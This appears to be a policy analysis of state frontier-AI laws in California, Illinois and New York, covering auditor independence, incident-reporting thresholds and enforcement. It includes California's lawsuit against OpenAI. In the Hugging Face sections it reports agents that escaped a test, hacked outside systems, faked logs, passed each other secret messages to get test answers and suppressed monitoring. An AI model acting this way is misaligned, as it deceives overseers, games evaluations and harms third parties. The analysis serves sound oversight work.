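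State officials can also ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. The developer must keep the full version while it has a frontier model deployed and for five years afterwards. A developer that skips the audit risks the act's usual civil penalty. There is no separate penalty for an unfavorable report, but if it describes a broken promise, the attorney general may be able to sue over that.

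Because the framework duty starts on the same day, the first auditors will have little history under Illinois law to examine. The act also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor should still check whether the developer followed its own process for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe one. But the act does not require the auditor to confirm that the developer reported every incident to the state, which is a strange omission because a company may be tempted to hide an embarrassing one.

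### Following the plan and being safe

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of outside review. A compliance review checks whether a company follows its safety framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. Illinois requires a compliance review.

A company can pass a compliance review and still release a dangerous model. Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer with $2 billion in revenue, promises to give every new model a written exam on pathogens and withhold any that scores above 90%. Its next model scores 82%. The auditor confirms that Calder tested the right version, marked the answers correctly, showed the result to the managers named in its framework, and published an accurate summary. The auditor then signs the report because Calder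 has complied.

Three months later, university biologists find that the model can correct a beginner's mistakes from photographs of the experiments. This is substantial help towards making a pathogen, and the written exam never measured it. The model is unsafe even though Calder kept its promise and the auditor did the job properly.

The rule against false statements might bring an Illinois auditor closer to judging safety, because the audit covers the section containing that rule. If Calder had announced that its model gave "no meaningful help" with biological weapons, an auditor who thought the exam too weak to support that claim would have good reason to say so. But the act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a cautious auditor might prefer to check only records.

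Vague frameworks are a problem for auditors as well as the public. If a developer promises only "appropriate" safeguards, an auditor will struggle to identify any that the developer failed to apply.

Some proposals would also have auditors judge adequacy. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a law requiring developers to work with independent evaluators, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The evaluators would use the developer's most capable models, question the company, and publish a review of its latest risk report. They would say whether the analysis was rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether they disagreed with the company's overall risk estimate. A draft federal bill would also have auditors assess whether a framework is adequate.

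Illinois should have asked auditors for an opinion on whether a company's framework is good enough. The state could require the auditor to publish this opinion without attaching a penalty to it, since experts will often disagree and it would be unfair to penalise a company whenever its auditor had doubts. Readers would then know if an expert who had seen the full results was worried.

### What California's two laws create

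Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires any developer to have an audit, so the title of Ramos's local news report, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, is misleading.

AB 1405, as enacted, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

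To register, an auditor has to describe its services, list its certifications and explain its procedures. Registration is not a test of competence, and the agency must state that it does not endorse anyone on the register. But registered auditors have to follow rules on independence, skill and record-keeping, and each report must disclose any material gaps in the evidence or access the company provided. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own profession's standards.

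SB 813 creates a more select group, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must develop criteria for choosing auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers are not required to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described the framework as voluntary in a California Senate press release.

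A developer has less reason to volunteer for an audit than it would have had under the original bill. The March 2025 version offered immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if an approved private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That immunity would have been valuable to developers, but dangerous if the certifier had missed something. Under the enacted law, a court can consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

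Both laws may still help in Illinois. SB 315 has no guidance on how a developer should find a competent auditor, and California's criteria for verification organisations are due on the day the Illinois duty begins. The register may follow a year later, after the first round of audits has started.

### The case for audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent argument for auditing. It argues that publication alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Customers face the same problem with company accounts and food supplies, where independent auditors examine private information and publish conclusions that others can rely on.

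Outside audits fit the state laws well because developers can redact what they publish. A government agency could review the unredacted versions instead, but it would have to hire scarce experts. Private auditors could do the work at the developers' expense.

An auditor could also have helped resolve the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. With access to OpenAI's internal documents, the auditor could have checked whether staff had read the disputed rule the same way before the release, and how they concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

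Brundage and his co-authors wanted auditors to examine the whole company as well as its models. A secure model can still cause harm if someone steals its weights from a badly protected server, or if managers ignore a warning from their own testers. SB 315 partly follows this approach by requiring a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority to do the job.

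Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, and compulsory audits would bring those organisations business. Support from the leading developers is more telling, because they would have to pay for the audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, and the Assembly committee reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants testing and auditing to be compulsory for frontier models, as they are for aircraft.

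### Few auditors and no agreed standard

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups wrote in a letter opposing AB 1405 that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct, and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly committee thought this might explain why California's legislators had often proposed audits and then removed them, as they did with SB 53 and bills on health care and companion chatbots.

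SB 315 directs auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase familiar from financial auditing. Accountants have detailed rules for checking a company's revenue, but no equivalent rules exist for deciding whether a developer has tested a model for deception. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same evidence and disagree about what counts as substantial compliance.

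Still, Illinois needs auditors for only a handful of companies, and checking compliance takes less scientific expertise than judging safety. An ordinary auditing firm can establish whether a test took place and whether the right manager approved the release. For the technical parts, it can hire specialists or join a group of firms with different skills, as Brundage and colleagues suggested. Requiring audits also gives auditing firms a reason to train staff, which they are unlikely to do if they aren't sure they will have customers.

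Brundage and colleagues also proposed four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. They recommended that frontier AI developers in general start at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice. The most advanced developers should soon move to the second, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

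SB 315 does not specify how thorough an audit must be. An auditor who reads only the documents the developer supplies may not notice that a failed test is missing. The act grants access to "materials" but does not mention interviewing staff or running the model, although an auditor could argue that both are necessary. Illinois should make this access explicit before 2028.

Nobody in Illinois is responsible for inspecting the auditors. The paper recommended a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. California can remove an auditor from its register, which is a modest step toward such oversight.

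### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under SB 315, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that criticises a client may lose the next contract, and with so few frontier developers, one client could provide much of its income. The ban on result-based pay does not remove this pressure, because the developer can pay the full fee and hire a more agreeable auditor the following year.

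The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. The state required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the factories chose and paid the auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories and published the results in 2013. About half the factories stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

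Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varies between plants), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

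The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the pay or the repeated measurements. Its auditors also measured something that anyone with the right equipment could measure again. An AI auditor who decides that a company "substantially complied" is making a judgement, which is harder to expose as false. That makes it easier to be generous to a client, so the Gujarat result is more worrying for AI.

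The table compares the two states' rules on independence with what Brundage and colleagues proposed.

| Subject | Illinois, SB 315 | California, AB 1405 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Compulsory disclosure of financial relationships |
| Payment | By the developer, but not dependent on results | Reasonable payment allowed | Urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company |
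| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned | Auditors must be genuinely independent |
| Changing jobs | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; 12-month wait for staff who recently worked on the matter at the developer | Waiting periods for moves in both directions |

An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version allows an auditor to apply for a job with a developer within days of signing a favourable report on it.

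Illinois could adopt the main features of the Gujarat experiment with little new administrative work. SB 315 already makes each large developer pay a share of the cost of administering the act. The state could collect audit fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself, and have a second firm repeat part of each audit. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal likewise included government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer.

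### Confidential material

Developers have good reason to worry about showing outsiders their records. A leaked test result might help someone make a weapon, and a stolen description of a training method could be very valuable to a rival. Brundage and colleagues replied that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. They suggested showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

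SB 315 allows such precautions, but it may allow too many. An auditor who cannot take notes or keep copies will struggle to defend a critical finding that the company disputes. The restrictions could also conflict with California's AB 1405, which requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. A developer that wanted one audit to serve in both states would have to let the auditor keep more documentation than Illinois requires.

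A sensible compromise would be to store the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises, under a seal that only the auditor or a court could open. The published report should also state which records the auditor asked for and did not get. California will require auditors to disclose such gaps from 2029, and SB 315 does not prevent an Illinois auditor from doing so earlier.

### Models that change between audits

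Developers release new models and modify old ones many times a year, so a yearly audit can quickly go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warned that an accurate finding may become misleading "within days or weeks". They wanted each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and monitor the fastest-changing parts of a system automatically.

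Illinois's yearly audit works best for checking things that change slowly, such as whether a company has an effective safety committee and protects its model weights. The audit will often come too late to stop a bad release, because SB 315 doesn't require a developer to wait for its auditor before deploying a new model.

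## Whether the laws reach accidents in training and internal use

The best-known AI accident of 2026 happened inside OpenAI during a test, and one of the models involved was a prototype the company did not plan to release. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, so the public would not have learned of this accident from one. The law's other reporting duties do apply inside the company, but most depend on death, injury or enormous damage.

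### What developers must tell the state

California law requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law does not limit this duty to released models. The report must include the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Because the 15 days run from discovery, a developer that monitors its models poorly may have few incidents to report.

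SB 53 requires a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If a model had escaped and was about to interfere with a hospital's equipment, but had not yet hurt anyone, the law might not require a warning unless the model had also deceived its developer.

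New York and Illinois require ordinary reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of warning other possible victims, although the developer will know less about what happened when it reports. California lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so it could shorten its deadline without demanding a complete account at once.

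The public will see very little of this information. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of them, but only from 1 January 2027 and with the details combined and anonymised.

Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could give the state early warning about a model that nobody outside the company has seen. But the statute does not prescribe a method for the assessments. It requires the office to review incident reports but does not expressly require a review of the summaries. A quarterly summary would also usually arrive too late to help stop an attack.

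### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The agents ran on models including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

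OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on the attack, and Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, summarised their reports. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The agents were apparently trying to get the answers to the test.

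Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the state's lawsuit. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other public models, datasets or applications. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. None of these accounts mentions an injury.

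METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI research group, but OpenAI restricted their work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At the company's request, they also agreed not to judge how well its safeguards or its response had worked.

Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also entered outside systems without permission. Reuters then linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed that incident, Mission Local noted. The state's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents. If so, voluntary disclosure left out most of them.

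### Why California did not count the attack

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and on the published facts the attack clearly does not meet three of them.

**Model weights.** Accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without permission is reportable under SB 53 only if it results in death or bodily injury. The attack would therefore not have been reportable under this part even if the agents had stolen a frontier model. A developer also would not have to report that a person had copied weights worth billions of dollars if nobody was hurt. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that includes property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects,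 but it does not widen the duty to report.

A developer's loss of control of a frontier model also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but that doesn't count without such harm.

**Catastrophic harm.** Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also counts. The agents' cyberattack was the kind of event the law covers, because they carried it out with no meaningful human oversight. But access to five datasets falls far short of the law's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

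**Deception of the developer.** This part requires no actual harm, so it comes closest to covering the attack. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The faked logs and secret messages look like deception of this kind. Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation, which would exclude the attack, but the statute exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. The law can therefore cover an accident during an ordinary capability test.

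The case then depends on whether the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It arguably did, since hundreds of agents attacked a real company and some hid what they were doing. Similar models might do enormous damage if they attacked a hospital network or a bank. But these agents were pursuing a narrow goal and did limited harm. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also reduced the models' guardrails for the test. Their behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to that of a released model.

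In the quoted remark, Snow does not explain which condition the attack failed to meet. The argument for a duty to report is stronger than his answer suggests, because the statute does not define a material increase in risk and does not require the attack itself to cause a catastrophe. Still, a developer could honestly have reached the same conclusion as the state.

A later discovery may fit the deception part better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the agents did this deceptively during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to decide how much the behaviour increased catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential,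 outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one.

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That makes sense for a stolen laptop or a leaked password, but it is a poor reason to leave out a cyberattack that a developer's own models carried out without instructions, which is one of the dangers listed in SB 53.

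### New York, Illinois and the older bills

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 was in force in July 2026. Both states' reporting duties begin in January 2027 and use California's four-part definition, so a similar attack would raise the same doubts there about whether it qualifies. If the duties had already applied and the attack had qualified, a report would have been due by 24 July in New York or Illinois and by 5 August in California, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

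New York's original bill had a definition better suited to this kind of accident. San Francisco Public Press reported in September 2025 that the bill covered incidents providing "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including a model acting without a user's request and a loss of human control. A spokesman for Senator Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor, said that the definition could include events that had not yet led to harm. The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted it more easily, because the state would not have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI. New York dropped this wording when it rewrote the act to match SB 53, so its law has the same gap as California's.

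New York may be able to fix this sooner than California, because its DIGIT office can consider additional reporting requirements. The office probably cannot change the statute's definition by rule, but it might be able to require separate notices of near misses.

Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, his vetoed 2024 bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the bill's reporting requirement. The bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, and the definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request. The state would still have had to accept that the attack increased the risk of harm on the very large scale the bill covered.

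It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have led to mandatory audits and required developers to take extra measures against loss of control. But the bill would have allowed developers to keep testing models that were too dangerous to release, and this accident happened during a test. The bill would have helped only if it led OpenAI to improve its safeguards.

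### Proposals to amend SB 53

OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53, published on 21 August 2026, would require developers to monitor frontier models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity to stop models getting around a developer's internal controls.

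This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it might not cover an agent that took over a public website without reaching any confidential information. Monitoring helps the state only if the developer has to report what it finds, so legislators would also need to change the definition of a critical safety incident. Otherwise, a developer could watch its agents attack another company and have no clear duty to tell the state.

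The law also defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer could argue that a model that has not yet passed that total is not a frontier model, even if the company plans to use much more computing power. An amendment should say that the reporting duty covers models still in training that are expected to pass the threshold.

SB 53's yearly review would not fix this gap, although Governor Newsom's office defended the law in September by saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Department of Technology must use the review to reconsider the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not that of a critical safety incident.

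Newsom's expert group recommended broader changes in November, including expanding incident reporting and cutting the ordinary deadline to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California would then have a shorter deadline than New York or Illinois. The group also wanted developers to show that they could shut down a model in an emergency, and to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. From that disclosure, the state would learn about a kind of internal use that SB 53 barely mentions.

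At an October hearing on SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, promised a comprehensive package of AI bills (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, 2026, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*). Legislators appear not to have introduced an amending bill by late November, and they could not propose new bills until they returned on 7 December.

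### How much developers should report

A wider definition could swamp the state with trivial notices. European regulators faced this problem in 2018, when organisations had to start reporting many data breaches within 72 hours. A few months later, the UK's data protection regulator was receiving about 500 calls a week on its breach line. Roughly a third came from organisations that then decided their breach did not need reporting.

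But that rule covered a very large number of organisations, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the Office of Emergency Services would receive 400, or about eight a week, which a small expert team could manage.

The number of notices could rise sharply if the law counted every attempt to break a rule. During training, an agent might try to open a blocked website thousands of times, and a separate notice for each attempt would make the serious cases hard to find. Ziosi and her co-authors rightly list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks. The office also needs people who can do the sorting. Michael Chen, one of the report's co-authors, has since joined the office.

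California should require a prompt report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or disables its developer's monitoring during real work, even if nobody is hurt. Developers could report blocked attempts and minor failures as totals in the quarterly summaries they already send. Officials would then learn quickly of another attack like the one on Hugging Face, and could still see whether smaller failures were becoming more common.

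A wider duty to report incidents might lead developers to look for them less carefully, since they cannot report what they do not discover. SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to report an incident, not for having one, but a company may still fear that its report will help the state sue it. This is a good reason to combine the wider duty with OpenAI's monitoring proposal, so that developers cannot avoid reporting incidents by choosing not to look for them.

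## How attorneys general can enforce the laws

The attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can investigate and sue companies. California, New York and Illinois rely on their attorneys general to penalise developers that break the frontier laws. The fines are tiny for a leading laboratory, but attorneys general also have broader powers under much older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used those powers in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

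### Penalties under the frontier laws

SB 53 penalises large frontier developers for four kinds of breach, listed in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*:

- failing to publish a required document or send it to the state, or producing one that does not comply with the law;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
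- failing to comply with its own safety framework.

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A company in Hugging Face's position cannot sue under this section, and neither can a member of the public or a city's own lawyers. The section provides only for money and does not mention a court order that would make a developer run a missing test or correct a misleading report.

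New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Both states also leave these lawsuits to the attorney general and give private parties no right to sue over a developer's safety duties.

SB 53's penalty section has no rule for counting violations. Suppose Calder, the imaginary developer, promises to run a biological test on every model and skips it on four. A court might count one violation or four. If a company concealed 50 reportable incidents and each counted separately, the maximum penalty would be $50 million in California and $148 million in New York, where the first violation has a lower maximum.

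### The fines against a laboratory's revenue

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The leading laboratories now earn far more than that. According to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

| Revenue | $1 million fine as a share | $3 million fine as a share |
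|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the legal threshold) | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| $4.59 billion (Anthropic, 2025) | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| $33.24 billion (Anthropic, January to September 2026) | 0.003% | 0.009% |

A fine of 0.003% would be $1.80 for a person who earned $60,000 in those nine months. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

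A developer may therefore save money by breaking a promise. Suppose delaying a new model by a week to finish its safety tests would cost a developer 1% of that week's revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, that would be about $13 million, thirteen times California's maximum fine for a single violation.

Besides any fine, a company that is sued has to pay lawyers and hand over internal documents, and its customers may read about the case. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and a bank or hospital among them might well reconsider its contract if a court found that the company had lied about safety. These pressures are weaker for a developer whose customers are less cautious.

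California's legislators considered larger fines. An earlier version of SB 53 allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to the California State Assembly committee that reviewed the bill. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every 80 minutes in the third quarter. SB 1047 would have tied its largest penalties to the cost of training the model. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue for developers of general-purpose models, which would be about $138 million for Anthropic based on its 2025 revenue.

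The states should also set their maximum penalty as a percentage of revenue. A fixed amount that might worry a company just over the threshold is trivial for the companies most likely to build a dangerous model. With a percentage, the penalty would also rise as those companies grow, so legislators would not have to keep amending the figure.

### What New York's office adds

An attorney general needs to know whom the law covers and what it requires. New York has made its DIGIT office, in the Department of Financial Services, partly responsible for determining this. Large developers must register with the office, name their main owners every two years and pay a share of its running costs.

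Officials can use the ownership statement to check claims of exemption quickly, because a developer's affiliates count towards the $500 million threshold. If a small laboratory claimed to be exempt, they could see whether a much larger company owned it. The penalty for failing to file is up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year. That is very little for a large developer, but a missed filing is easy to prove.

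DIGIT's power to write rules matters more, because it could make vague frameworks easier to enforce. If DIGIT required each company to specify in its framework which tests it runs and who approves a release, the attorney general could check the company's records against those commitments. Such a rule would probably help enforcement more than a larger fine would.

The department has experience with such rules. Since 2017 it has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to follow detailed cybersecurity rules, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting certain incidents. In January 2025 it obtained a $2 million penalty from PayPal after security failures exposed customers' Social Security numbers. But its staff know much more about banks than about frontier models, and the attorney general must still bring the lawsuits over the RAISE Act's main duties. DIGIT and the attorney general's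 new AI unit will need to share what they learn.

### Employees as sources of evidence

A developer's employees often know about a broken promise long before the state does. If Calder falsely claimed to have completed its biological tests, its published report might look convincing, but a researcher who knew that results were missing could tell the attorney general which records to ask for.

SB 53 protects employees who give such information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or an internal investigator, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises state laws. Companies must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, ask the court for a fast temporary order, and recover reasonable legal fees if they win.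 The court can also make the employer prove that it had a legitimate reason for its actions.

These employees can sue under SB 53, although other private people cannot. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places their protections in the state's Labor Code, while the $1 million penalty applies to a separate chapter on developers' safety duties. A developer that fires a whistleblower therefore faces a lawsuit from the employee instead of that penalty.

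SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the company's computers and notices agents sending one another secret messages might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law. Since SB 53 leaves many dangerous events unregulated, legislators should extend its protections to everyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors.

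Illinois has similar whistleblower protections in SB 315. New York's RAISE Act has none, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects some workers who report a serious danger to public safety.

### Subpoenas, unfair competition and public nuisance

Attorneys general had considerable power over AI companies before any state passed a frontier law. In California, the attorney general can serve an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony, before filing a lawsuit. If the company refuses, the attorney general can ask a court to order it to comply. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general get a developer's full safety protocol on request. SB 53 has no such provision, so a subpoena is the main way to get the parts a developer redacts.

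The state can then sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans three broad kinds of business practice:

- **Unlawful practices** break some other law. The attorney general can take almost any statute and use a breach of it as the basis for an unfair competition claim.
- **Unfair practices** may be wrong even if no other law forbids them. Judges often weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, although California courts disagree about the exact test in consumer cases.
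- **Fraudulent practices** are likely to deceive the public. The state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The rule on unlawful practices could fill a gap in SB 53. If a developer ignored its safety framework, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to follow it, as well as for the $1 million penalty. An injunction could also help against a smaller frontier developer that lied about catastrophic risk, because SB 53 forbids such lies but penalises only large developers for them.

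Private plaintiffs might try the same approach. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed customers to base an unfair competition claim on a federal banking law that gave them no right to sue. Whether plaintiffs could do the same with SB 53 appears to be an open question. A developer would argue that legislators reserved enforcement of the law for the attorney general, but the penalty section reserves only the civil penalty.

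A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. A traditional example is a factory that fills a neighbourhood with smoke. A court can order whoever is responsible to "abate" the nuisance, which means removing the hazard or paying for its removal.

| | SB 53 penalty | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The attorney general, local prosecutors, and people who have lost money or property | Mainly public officials |
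| What they must prove | One of four breaches by a large developer | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Substantial and unreasonable harm to many people |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, for public officials only; return of money or property | The cost of removing the hazard |
| Court orders | Not mentioned | Injunction | Order to remove the hazard |

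### People v. OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

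The California Attorney General's Office argues in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, and that it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments. OpenAI had assured the public that it kept these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. Yet, according to the complaint, it ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

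That account may help the state. OpenAI could argue that it did not know its agents had escaped, but it would then have to explain how it missed an attack by hundreds of agents after promising constant oversight.

The state cites other incidents, including agents gaining administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports a further allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. It cautions that the 80 or more losses of control OpenAI reported to the state are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

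#### The two claims and what the state wants

The first claim, unfair competition, covers OpenAI's alleged statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The second is public nuisance. The state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs the testing's value to society, according to International Business Times UK.

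Bonta wants injunctions, the return of any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation the state proves.

The total penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Counting 80 losses of control against both defendants would bring the total to only $400,000, while counting each misleading message that reached a customer could make it very large. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each of about 275,000 deceptive communications, and an appeals court upheld $302 million of the penalty in 2022. OpenAI's safety statements may be harder to count, because many were public posts rather than brochures sent to particular doctors or patients.

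The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still support the claim of unlawful business practices. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53 penalises similar conduct, but it applies to statements about catastrophic risk and promises in a developer's published framework. It also excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, while the state can win an unfair competition claim over a statement that was merely likely to deceive.

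The Office of Emergency Services had already said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report. The office did not decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework or described its safeguards honestly.

#### The dispute over the subpoenas

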